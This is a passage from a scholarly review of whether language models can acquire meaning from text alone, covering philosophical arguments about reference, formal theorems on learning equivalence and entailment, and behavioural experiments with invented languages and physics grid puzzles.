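So the thesis could be true even if the prediction is false, just as the no-meaning claim could be true however many right answers a model gives. Bender and Koller come close to separating the two when they discuss models that learned to translate to some extent from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to connect them. If these models matched ones trained on real translations, they write, that would seem to contradict their conclusion or else show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If someone chooses the second option every time a model succeeds, no performance can count against their thesis, but the thesis no longer gives us any reason to expect the octopus to fail.

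### Learning what nobody shows you

I think the weakest part of the argument is its premise that a learner can't recover a relation from one side of it. Statisticians routinely infer things they never observe. From a long record of how much ice cream someone eats each day, a statistician could work out that there are two kinds of day, how long a run of each tends to last, and which kind each day probably was. She wouldn't know that one kind is hot, but with a single thermometer reading she could work that out and infer the weather on hundreds of days when nobody measured it.

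Michael makes a similar argument about colour. Suppose O has learned from the messages where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, but has no idea what "light" or "warm" means. He swims ashore and asks A to show him the two ends of each scale. He can now pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown him anything that colour. Michael's answer is that O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender granted, in an online discussion of the paper, that a learner with a "toe hold" could in principle learn a lot from the patterns in language.

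Java code may itself contain evidence of what it means. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a function returns the right value for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn what Java means from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Michael replies that the developers need not do anything. A test might begin "assertEquals(f(x)," and continue with the correct value, so predicting the next token means working out what *f* returns for *x*. Other clues are less direct. The numbers programmers use to look up items in a list nearly always fall within the list's length, which gives a learner some evidence of how the arithmetic must work. Michael adds that programmers choose which cases to test, and a learner might not be able to separate their habits from the rules of the language.

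English text contains evidence of what people mean, much as unit tests show what code should do. People write down instructions and then what happened when they followed them, and they write corrections such as "No, I meant the other window". A sceptic can rightly say that these sentences are only more form, but they carry information about intents, and the argument holds only if form carries none. How much a learner can recover from such text is partly a mathematical question, and there are theorems on both sides.

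The argument still supports a narrower claim, that text may give a learner most of the structure of the relation between words and things but not the final connection to the things themselves. That connection would have to come from somewhere else, and the words may already have had it when the model received them.

### Do a model's words refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants at a picnic happen to leave tracks in the sand that spell it. In the other, Luke, a logic student, texts it. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not Giuseppe Peano. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything.

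Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference. He has read one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong, so his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. According to externalism, a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, Luke refers to Peano because he got the name through a chain of people that leads back to Peano. In Putnam's example, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when she says "elm", because her community includes experts who can.

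If that is how reference works, the training text contains words with histories, not just bare forms. A model's word "Peano" might then refer to Peano for the same reason that Luke's does, although the model has never met anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine a person, Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English through a screen that displays text and sends his replies. Most people would agree that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber.

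Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose words it uses. They don't claim to have shown that models' words do refer. The difficulty is whether a model has the required intention. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same person as the people they learned it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you haven't referred to the emperor. Small children have this intention, so it can't be very sophisticated, but ants don't have it, and it is hard to say whether a language model does.

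Millière and Buckner describe two proposals from 2025 for how a model's words could refer without an intention on the model's part. Koch argues that the model's design can take the place of that intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use, which keeps the words' reference the same. Pepp rejects the requirement of an intention and argues that mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

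Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with the example of a photocopier. If a page of a Shakespeare biography falls into a broken copier that switches itself on, the copy still refers to Shakespeare because it inherits its meaning from the page, even though nobody intended to make it. Language models are a harder case because they write sentences nobody has written before. If a program copied single words from a library at random and happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would have a history, but the whole sentence would be an accident, like the ants' tracks. But a program that took real sentences and swapped the names could produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program preserves the original sentence's structure.

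Lederman and Mahowald use the term "bibliotechnism" for the view that a language model is a kind of library. On this view, a model trained on intelligible text writes intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. A model's new sentences can therefore inherit meaning from its training text without the model having any beliefs or intentions. Proponents of this view agree with Bender that there is nobody behind the text, but deny that this makes the text meaningless.

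They then describe a problem for their proposal. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, but presumably no human had ever called him Marion Starlight, so GPT-4 could not have inherited the name's reference from human use. They call this the novel reference problem. The problem would be harder if a model drew a new picture out of keyboard characters and named its parts.

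The name's reference might come from whoever wrote the prompt, but Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random generator had produced the same prompt. They find it simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. Anyone who gives that theory some credence should treat such cases as some evidence that models have intentions. But the name might get its reference without the model having any intentions, because the words around it have ordinary histories and together describe Robespierre. This explanation would not work as easily for the parts of a new picture.

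### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meanings only when the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, what she meant determines what the sentence means on that occasion, even when every listener understands it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, arguing that any string of characters could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker's attitudes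 are needed to select one.

For Sita to have the intention, they require only that a thought containing her concept of the animal cause her to say "bat". They argue that a language model can't have anything inside it that plays the role of that concept, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket.

This is true only of the list the model looks up at the start, before the layers recalculate it. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which the model represents differently in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". So a model may have one internal state for the animal bat and another for the cricket bat, and each may affect what it writes next. It is an open question whether such states amount to concepts, but the claim Hattiangadi and Schoubye use to rule them out is wrong.

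They reply to the photocopier example that a copier keeps the meaning of a page because it hardly changes the page, while a language model changes its text a great deal. They also imagine English\*, a language with the same sentences as English in the same proportions but with very different meanings. A model trained on English\* would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, so, they argue, models can't be sensitive to whether text is intelligible. But both texts are intelligible, to different communities. The example shows that a model's internal workings don't determine which of the two languages it is using, and externalists say the same about people. On their view, the model trained on English would refer to English things and the model trained on English\* to English\* things, because their words came from different communities.

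Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from what models write. They say readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text and give it "ersatz" meaning. On their view, if a chatbot is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly, there is no fact about whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. This is hard to accept, because the answer itself calls the bat a mammal.

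Lisa Miracchi Titus reached a related conclusion in 2024. As Millière and Buckner summarize it, she argues that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the behaviour of language models better than sensitivity to meaning does. Her claim is about which explanation works best, not about the definition of meaning, so experiments on what happens inside the models bear on it directly.

### Meaning as a place among other words

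A different reply to Bender and Koller rejects their definition of meaning. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning depends on its connections to other concepts, especially in inference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models learn such connections. They noted that "justice" is meaningful without standing for any object one could point to, and that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful though none exist. Text is a rich source of evidence about how concepts relate, because people use those concepts when they write.

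Logical words are the easiest case. Someone who means "and" by "and" will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer each of A and B from "A and B". On this view, there is nothing more to know about the word, so a model whose outputs reliably follow the same pattern also means "and" by it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND-gate has the same pattern. Its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, where 1 and 0 can stand for high and low voltage or any other pair of states. The pattern is the meaning of "and" only if A and B are statements that can be true or false. That is right, but applying it to language models depends on their earlier conclusion that the models' sentences state nothing, which the AND-gate example doesn't independently support.

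Millière and Buckner list harder problems. If a word's meaning depends on all its connections, then changing one connection could change the meaning of every word. It is also unclear how relations among symbols could determine what would make a sentence true. Ned Block, whose version of the theory Piantadosi and Hill draw on, was unsure whether a concept's role is its content or only helps determine it. He also included connections to the senses and to action in that role, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward way. So the theory gives good grounds for saying that language models understand "and", fair grounds for "justice" and weak grounds for "coconut". Bender and Koller's example was a coconut, so the theory answers them only partly at best.

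### "It only predicts the next word"

People often argue more simply that a language model can't understand anything because all it does is predict the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, which treats the task a model was trained on as a full account of what the model can do. Natural selection favours owls that leave descendants, but owls do that partly by hearing mice under snow. Predicting the next word of a proof may likewise require following the proof.

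Millière and Buckner argue that the slogan's second mistake is to overlook post-training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a version of both mistakes when they write that models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish", and that any beliefs a model had would therefore be about correlations between tokens. That is like arguing that an owl's beliefs, if it has any, must be about its descendants because evolution selects for reproduction.

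Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, offer a more formal reply. They treat a language as a set of strings. The language's "derivative" with respect to a token is the set of strings left after removing that token from the end of every string that ends with it. A string belongs to the language if you can remove its tokens one at a time in this way and end with the empty string. Each pretraining example pairs a string from such a derivative with the removed token, so the model learns to recognize which strings belong to the language. Gomes and Shyam conclude that next-token prediction is a method of acquiring a language and tells us nothing about its later use. They add that this doesn't show that models understand anything.

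An argument from a model's design can still be a good one. For example, complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, has been used to prove limits on what Transformers can compute under certain constraints. The slogan, however, includes no argument connecting the training task to the supposed limit.

### Images, human ratings and checked answers

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained on text alone, and developers no longer train their main models that way. They write that a system trained on both text and grounding data could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. Their examples of grounding data include photographs and records of conversations marked to show whether the speakers succeeded in communicating.

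Human ratings are much like those records. A person asks for something, the model produces two answers, and a rater who knows what people usually want from such requests chooses the better one. In Bender and Koller's notation, the rating is evidence about which intent *i* goes with the expression *e*. Training on captioned pictures helps with a different part of the problem. It gives the model the link between words and sights that was missing from the example about the jumping dogs, but captions give it less evidence of what anyone wanted.

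Coelho Mollo and Millière think that human feedback matters more than pictures for giving a model internal states that are about the world. If bees as well as flies sometimes trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, we need a reason to say that the state represents flies and is sometimes mistaken, rather than that it represents flies-or-bees and is always right. A common answer is that evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so its function is to detect flies. Next-token prediction doesn't seem to give a model's internal states a function that involves the world, since a false sentence can be the most likely continuation. But when raters reward factual accuracy, post-training favours the states that help the model get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a text-only model can have states that are about the world, while a model trained on images might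 not.

Lederman and Mahowald object to giving post-training so much importance. They point out that a model that has only been pretrained also writes text that seems meaningful, and it would be odd if its text became meaningful only after a round of ratings. Schüle also objects, arguing that alignment training (post-training to make answers follow guidelines) mostly controls the output and leaves the internal representations largely unchanged.

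Schüle's point is less damaging than it looks, because on this theory a state's function depends on why training preserved it, and training can preserve a state without changing it. A bigger worry is that raters reward what they believe is accurate. If both truths and confident falsehoods please them, the state's function may be to please raters, just as the function of the frog's state might be to catch anything small and dark.

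Checked answers avoid that problem, at least where a program can do the checking. When developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, it learns from what happens when the code runs, information that Bender and Koller left out of their Java example. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to what current models know about programming, or to mathematics with checkable answers. It has more force for coconuts and bears, because no program checks whether the advice worked on the island.

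A defender of the argument can still say that pretraining supplies most of what a model knows, and that the grounding added afterwards is slight. Bender herself concedes that models trained on images and text have some understanding, but calls it "extremely thin". That is a much weaker position than saying that a system has no way to learn meaning. If understanding comes in degrees, researchers have to study a given model to find out how much it has.

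## Mathematical results on learning meaning from text

To prove a theorem about learning meaning from text, researchers must first replace "meaning" with something mathematically precise. Those who study the form-only argument have asked whether a learner can tell from text if two expressions have the same value, if one sentence follows from another, or what a speaker intended. Each theorem applies only to its own substitute for meaning, and most assume a learner far better than any real model.

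### Learning which expressions are equal

Bender and Koller conceded that unit tests might teach a learner something about what code means. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a learner could get from this kind of information. They imagined a learner that can pick any two expressions and any surrounding text, and an "oracle" that correctly reports whether the two have the same value there. This is more help than any collection of code could give.

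The learner must turn each expression into a representation, such as a number. A second program receives two representations and the text around the expressions, and decides whether the expressions are equal in that context. This program can't query the oracle, so anything the learner found out must be in the representations. If one pair of programs works for every language in a class, the class can be "emulated".

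Emulation is possible for "strongly transparent" languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it appears. Sums of whole numbers are an example, because 2+6 is 8 in any longer sum. In the proof, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each one equals the expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the list as the expression's representation. For both 2+2 and 3+1 it stops at 4, so they get the same representation. The search always ends, because the list includes the expression itself. The second program then only has to check whether two representations match.

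This result counts against the premise that nobody can recover a relation from examples of one side. But the learner recovers only which expressions are equivalent. For example, it learns that 2+2 equals 4, but not that "4" can describe a number of apples.

Program variables break transparency because the value of "x" depends on what the program assigned to it earlier. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which this makes emulation impossible. Each program in a language contains a visible number *n* and a function, leq(), that checks whether *n* is less than *M*. *M* is the same throughout a language but never appears in the text, and can be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to represent leq() and "True" so that the second program can tell, for every *n*, whether they are equal.

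Suppose *M* is infinite. Whatever *n* the learner tries, the oracle answers that leq() equals "True". The learner has to stop eventually, say after trying numbers up to 1,000. If *M* had been 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and built the same representations. But when *n* is 2,000, leq() is true in one language and false in the other. The second program gets the same inputs in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

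The theorem supports Bender and Koller's view that tests in code aren't always enough, but the missing ingredient is probably not grounding. A programmer who could run these programs, as Bender and Koller's Java learner could not, would see "True" every time up to the largest *n* she tried, and she couldn't tell whether *M* was 1,001 or infinite either. She and the learner fail for the same reason, which is that no finite number of tests can cover every *n*. If *n* has an upper limit, the problem disappears. With a limit of a million, the learner can find *M* in about 20 questions by halving the range each time.

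Merrill and colleagues write that they "do not prove anything about natural languages". They expect English to be harder than code, because the truth of many sentences depends on events outside the text. But emulation allows no mistakes, which is a stricter standard than we apply to people who understand English.

### A logic language with and without fixed meanings

The 2021 theorem shows what an ideal learner could do with an oracle. Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested real networks without one in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022). They invented a language of formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", and pretrained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 819 million lines, each stating that two formulas have the same truth value. No line equated a formula with just "true" or "false". They then trained a probe on the network's activations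 to judge whether two new formulas had the same truth value. The probe was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a probe on an untrained network. Without a probe, the trained network could also work out the truth value of a new formula with 97% accuracy.

The model learned this only when the training text also included lines stating that a formula equals itself. Without them, the probe did no better than chance. Those lines help establish what the equals sign means, and ordinary writing rarely contains anything so explicit.

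Wu and colleagues then changed one rule, so that "not true" in one part of a formula reversed the meaning of "true" in certain other parts. The strings stayed the same, but their values now depended on context. The probe's accuracy fell to 80%, so context made learning harder but far from impossible.

English isn't transparent either. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, although both names refer to the same man. If every expression kept the same meaning everywhere, swapping the names could not change the truth of the sentence. Wu and colleagues tested the largest GPT-2 and the large version of BERT on similar pairs. Someone may want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if she doesn't know he was that person, whereas anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos. Probes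 on both models were right about half the time, which is chance. The failure is weak evidence about what models can learn from text, because these are small models from 2018 and 2019, a probe can miss information that a network has, and further experiments suggested that the models could learn the distinction from labelled examples after pretraining.

### Working out entailment from how often people say things

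Ordinary text doesn't come with an oracle, but people mostly write what they believe. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that under idealized conditions this is enough to recover entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation in which the first is true.

Their simplest speaker is "uniformly truthful". She picks a sentence at random from those she believes, each equally likely, and keeps picking until she happens to stop. In this example, there are only three sentences, "Ann has a cat" means she has at least one, and speakers differ in what they believe about Ann. The belief probabilities in this table are invented.

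| What the speaker believes | Invented probability | What she can do next | Chance of each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has no cats | 0.50 | Say "Ann has no cats", or stop | 1/2 |
| Ann has one cat | 0.32 | Say "Ann has a cat", or stop | 1/2 |
| Ann has two cats | 0.18 | Say "Ann has a cat", say "Ann has two cats", or stop | 1/3 |

Only a speaker who believes Ann has two cats will begin with "Ann has two cats. Ann has a cat." The probability of that opening is 0.18 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.02. The probability of "Ann has two cats" twice in a row is also 0.02, so "Ann has two cats" entails "Ann has a cat".

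In the other direction, "Ann has a cat. Ann has two cats." again has a probability of 0.02. But speakers who believe Ann has one cat can also say "Ann has a cat" twice, so the probability of that repetition is (0.32 × 1/2 × 1/2) + 0.02 = 0.10. The two probabilities differ, so having a cat doesn't entail having two.

The proof works the same way for any number of sentences. Let *p*(*w*) be the probability of a situation *w*, and *n*(*w*) the number of options a speaker has in it. The probability of saying *x* twice, *p*(*xx*), is the sum of *p*(*w*)/*n*(*w*)² over all situations in which *x* is true. The probability of *x* followed by *y*, *p*(*xy*), is the same sum over the situations in which both are true. The difference between them is therefore

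*p*(*xx*) − *p*(*xy*) = the sum of *p*(*w*)/*n*(*w*)² over situations in which *x* is true and *y* is false.

Every term is positive, so the difference is zero only if no such situation exists, which is the definition of entailment.

Someone who knew only how often each text occurs could run this test without knowing what a cat is. Bender and Koller are right that the text shows only one side of the relation, but the speakers knew both sides, and their choices affected the frequencies. This is the clearest mathematical case against the premise that one side is never enough. However, the test recovers how the sentences are related but not which animal they are about, because replacing "cat" with "dog" throughout would leave every number in the example the same.

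People don't pick true sentences at random, and they seldom say the same thing twice. Merrill and colleagues therefore added a speaker who tries to be informative and brief, called "Gricean" after the philosopher Paul Grice. For this speaker, the test is whether *p*(*xy*)/*p*(*x*, end) equals *p*(*yy*)/*p*(*y*, end), where "end" means that the text stops. This means *y* should be as redundant after *x* as it is after itself. According to a later erratum, the two ratios can also be equal when *y* nearly contradicts *x*. The proof for the simpler speaker doesn't have this problem, because its positive terms can't cancel.

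Even a correct test needs accurate sentence probabilities, and counting sentences in the training data won't supply them for longer sentences. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A real model would have to generalize to sentences it had never seen, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

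They also proved a broader result that doesn't depend on Grice. Text determines any relation between meanings, such as entailment or contradiction, as long as a difference in that relation always changes the probability of some text. That condition is easy to accept, but the proof gives no method for finding the relation, and there may be no method that a computer could carry out.

### The entailment test on real models

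Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, ran the Gricean test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using pairs of English sentences that people had labelled. The test gives each pair a score, which should be close to zero for entailment and higher otherwise. The scores separated the two groups better than chance, and better than sentence length alone, but in the wrong direction, with entailed pairs scoring higher. The models gave a sentence a higher probability, not a lower one, when the sentence before entailed it.

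The reversed test worked better for models that were better at predicting text. In Pythia, a model whose developers saved copies during training, the test began to work quite suddenly after about a billion tokens. Sentences that depended on "and" or "or" followed the original theory instead, and those about numbers mostly did too.

Merrill and colleagues looked for the cause of the reversal in how people write. In books, encyclopedia articles, news and reviews, they found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them, compared with at most about 0.001% for a speaker who always avoided redundancy. Many of these sentences repeated a point for emphasis, as when a reviewer who found a lemon in a beer added "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up or drew a conclusion. A modified theory, in which speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed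 something, didn't explain the reversal. One in which speakers explain first and conclude afterwards might, but it doesn't yet explain the exceptions.

The experiment is decent evidence that predicting text teaches a model something related to entailment. It is much weaker evidence for the theory, which got the direction wrong. The reversed test may also detect things other than entailment, because a sentence that follows from another tends to reuse its words, and that alone would make it more likely. This explanation fits the surface-statistics claim, and controlling for length doesn't rule it out.

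### How much one utterance leaves open

Equality and entailment are relations between expressions, whereas Bender and Koller defined meaning in terms of what speakers intend. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, proved a limit on recovering that. In their model, a speaker has an intended meaning *M* in a context *C* and produces an utterance *U*. If a listener has only *U*, the probability *p* of identifying *M* correctly satisfies

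*p* ≤ 1 − (*H*(*M*|*U*) − *H*₂(*p*)) / log₂(*k* − 1).

Here *k* is the number of possible meanings, and *H*(*M*|*U*) is the listener's uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, given the words. *H*₂(*p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *p*. If "It's cold in here" leaves four intentions equally likely, *H*(*M*|*U*) is two bits and the formula gives 25%, the same as guessing. No amount of training text changes this, because the missing information is in the context.

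Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on Mandarin, whose speakers often drop pronouns, so that "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" They used about 900,000 lines of television subtitles, a fifth of them without the pronoun, and trained classifiers to identify the pronoun from the activations of six models. The theoretical maximum accuracy was about 93%. Copying the pronoun when it was present and otherwise guessing "I" scored 85%, and the models did little better. The models also scored below the theoretical maximum in a game where players described colours to each other.

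The theorem is sound, but it applies to a single utterance stripped of all context, including the preceding conversation. Language models usually have that conversation, which often shows who "you" is. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to later work. A native speaker who heard only the isolated line would face the same limit, and this wouldn't mean she didn't understand Mandarin. The result supports Bender and Koller's point that listeners need the situation as well as the words, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn the words' conventional meanings.

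Limits like these can also depend on how strictly one defines success. Cheng and Cotterell mention E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem that, in general, no method can guarantee that a learner who sees only grammatical sentences will find the exact grammar. Researchers made progress by aiming to learn the probabilities of sentences instead.

### Whether structure is enough to fix reference

Some recent results build even more of their conclusion into their assumptions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate text, and gives conditions under which a next-token predictor recovers those concepts, up to differences that can't be determined from the text. Given that assumption, it is not surprising that the text carries information about the concepts.

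*A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It counts a symbol as groundable if following its definitions eventually leads to a member of a "grounding set", and defines a purely symbolic system as one whose grounding set is empty. No symbol in such a system is groundable, but this follows immediately from the definitions. The result restates Harnad's Chinese–Chinese dictionary example in mathematical notation and doesn't establish whether a model trained on human writing is that kind of system.

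*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, because they draw on words that people have already grounded. It does not prove that a model's words inherit their reference.

The substitution of dogs for cats raises the harder question of whether relations among words could ever determine what the words stand for. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the researcher Anders Søgaard's argument that models can probably learn what words refer to from raw text, because patterns of co-occurrence are stable across languages and media.

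Søgaard's argument is partly persuasive because cats and dogs are interchangeable only in a tiny language like the one in the table. English distinguishes them by describing dogs as barking, herding sheep and pulling sledges. If the relations among all the words matched the relations among things in only one way, the structure of the language would determine what each word stood for. None of these theorems shows that English has this property, and proving it would require a mathematical description of both the language and the world.

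## Behavioural tests of understanding

The theorems are about idealized learners. To find out what real models have learned, researchers usually ask them questions and score the answers. But a model can answer correctly either because it grasps the task or because it follows familiar wording, and a test can distinguish the two only if they lead to different answers.

Subject-verb agreement provides a simple example. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is "keys". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would prefer "is". If the sentence began "The keys to the cabinets", both methods would give "are", so we couldn't tell from the right answer which one the model had used. According to Millière and Buckner, many such tests indicate that modern models are sensitive to grammatical structure. In one experiment,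 researchers trained models only on text where the subject and verb were next to each other, and the models still chose the right verb when many words separated the two.

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the ability behind it. A tired speaker who says "the keys is" hasn't forgotten English grammar. A language model's test score can overstate or understate its competence.

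In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could decode messages written in a simple cipher. The decoding steps are the same for any message, but GPT-4 got 51% right when the message was a likely sequence of English words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The same year, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base nine, where 7 + 5 is 13, and GPT-4 did much worse than in base ten. These scores are now out of date, but later tests use the same method.

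### Invented languages

Zimmerman and colleagues wrote descriptions of invented languages with features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and gave them to models without any examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and counted Qwen3 as two models, with and without "thinking", in which it writes out its working before it answers. Llama 3 was a base model, with no post-training. Each of the five models produced 50 outputs for each of seven rules, making 1,750 outputs in total. Nearly every rule came in three differently worded versions.

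Three of the rules involve stories and letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". The first prompt asks for an ordinary English story. The second asks for the same thing but also lists the rare pairs. The third presents those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in it. If models only echoed the prompt, the last two prompts would produce about the same number of rare pairs. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the raw output that came from the list.

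| Model | English story | English story, rare pairs in prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 33% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The figure for Qwen3 with thinking is low because the raw output includes its working, which is in English. Without the working, the figure rises to 63%. Only Llama's stories in the new language were statistically indistinguishable from its English stories with the pairs in the prompt. This is good evidence against simple echoing, but the measure counts only letter pairs, so gibberish with the same letter pairs would score as well as a story.

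Two more rules require a second, irrelevant verb beside each main verb, marked with the ending "-qw". One version adds that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb and feel random. In English, verbs that appear close together tend to have related meanings, so a model following the usual patterns would pick a related one. All five models chose less similar verbs when prompted to, but they marked fewer verbs correctly.

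The remaining two rules are translations with an answer key, and they provide the strongest evidence. One requires about 15 changes at once. In the first system, "-qw" marks the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so a model that copied "-qw" unchanged would turn the past into the future. All five models came closer to the right answer than random strings did.

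The other translation is mostly into digits and punctuation, and the correct answer contains none of the characters in the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues scored outputs by how many short runs of characters they shared with the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. Qwen3 with thinking had a median score of 0.65 and occasionally produced exactly the right answer. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

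A model is very unlikely to produce an exact answer under that many rules by luck or recall. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. A model also could not splice the answer together from passages it had seen, or work it out from which characters usually follow those in the prompt.

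Zimmerman and colleagues state several limits:

- They claim only that models sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction against the usual patterns, and deny that this shows human-like understanding or reasoning.
- They examined outputs, so they can't tell whether a model that failed had missed the rule or had trouble producing the right form.
- Five models are too few to show which features of a model's design matter, and scores from different kinds of task aren't comparable.
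- The paper is the first of two parts. A copying error also made two of the three wordings identical for the English story with rare pairs in the prompt.

Llama, the only model tested that was trained purely to predict text, produced the weakest results, and a model that writes out its working produced the best. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the surface-statistics claim for post-trained models than for models that have only been pretrained.

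The models also did worse with the invented story language than with the double verbs, although the story language has fewer rules. The double-verb output still looks mostly like English. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that models learn abstract relationships but have trouble using them apart from the words they learned them in. That would explain why the digit translation was so hard, and it is a reason not to treat surface statistics and abstraction as mutually exclusive.

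### Physics in pictures

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, tried to show that models can talk about a concept without understanding it. They chose 52 concepts from school physics, such as gravity and buoyancy, and first checked that models could handle them in words. When the researchers blanked out the concept's name in a Wikipedia definition and offered four options, GPT-3.5 picked the right one 97% of the time and GPT-4 95%. Human judges found no factual errors in either model's own descriptions of the concepts.

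The researchers then presented the concepts as grids of coloured squares. Each pair of grids shows a scene before and after a change, such as an apple on a tree and then on the ground. Each question has three pairs of grids and four concepts to choose from. The test, called PhysiCo, has 600 questions. Of these, 400 use grids drawn for the test, and half of those 400 were set aside for development. The other 200 use grids that reminded the annotators of a physical concept, taken from an existing set of abstract puzzles called ARC. Three people who had not helped to design the test answered each question.

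| | Drawn for the test | Adapted from ARC |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| o3-mini | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o, shown images | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o1, shown images | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4 | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

GPT-3.5 defined the concepts almost perfectly but did little better than chance when they appeared in grids. This is what one would expect of a parrot, but the models may simply have misread the grids. Yu and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o describe 60 pairs, and it got the objects and changes right 86.7% of the time. At that rate, if its mistakes were independent, it would read all three pairs in a question correctly about 65% of the time. Misreading could therefore explain much of the gap with people, but not all of it. Practice on nine worked examples lowered GPT-4's score on the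 development questions from 41% to 33%.

DeepSeek-R1 tried to find an exact rule that would turn each first grid into the second. That works for ARC puzzles, where the first grid determines the second, but not for drawings that only illustrate a concept. If clearer instructions would help, as Yu and colleagues think they might, some of R1's low score reflects a misunderstanding of the test rather than of physics. The ARC questions are also somewhat subjective. In a sample of them, people answered 10.4% of the time that none of the four options fitted.

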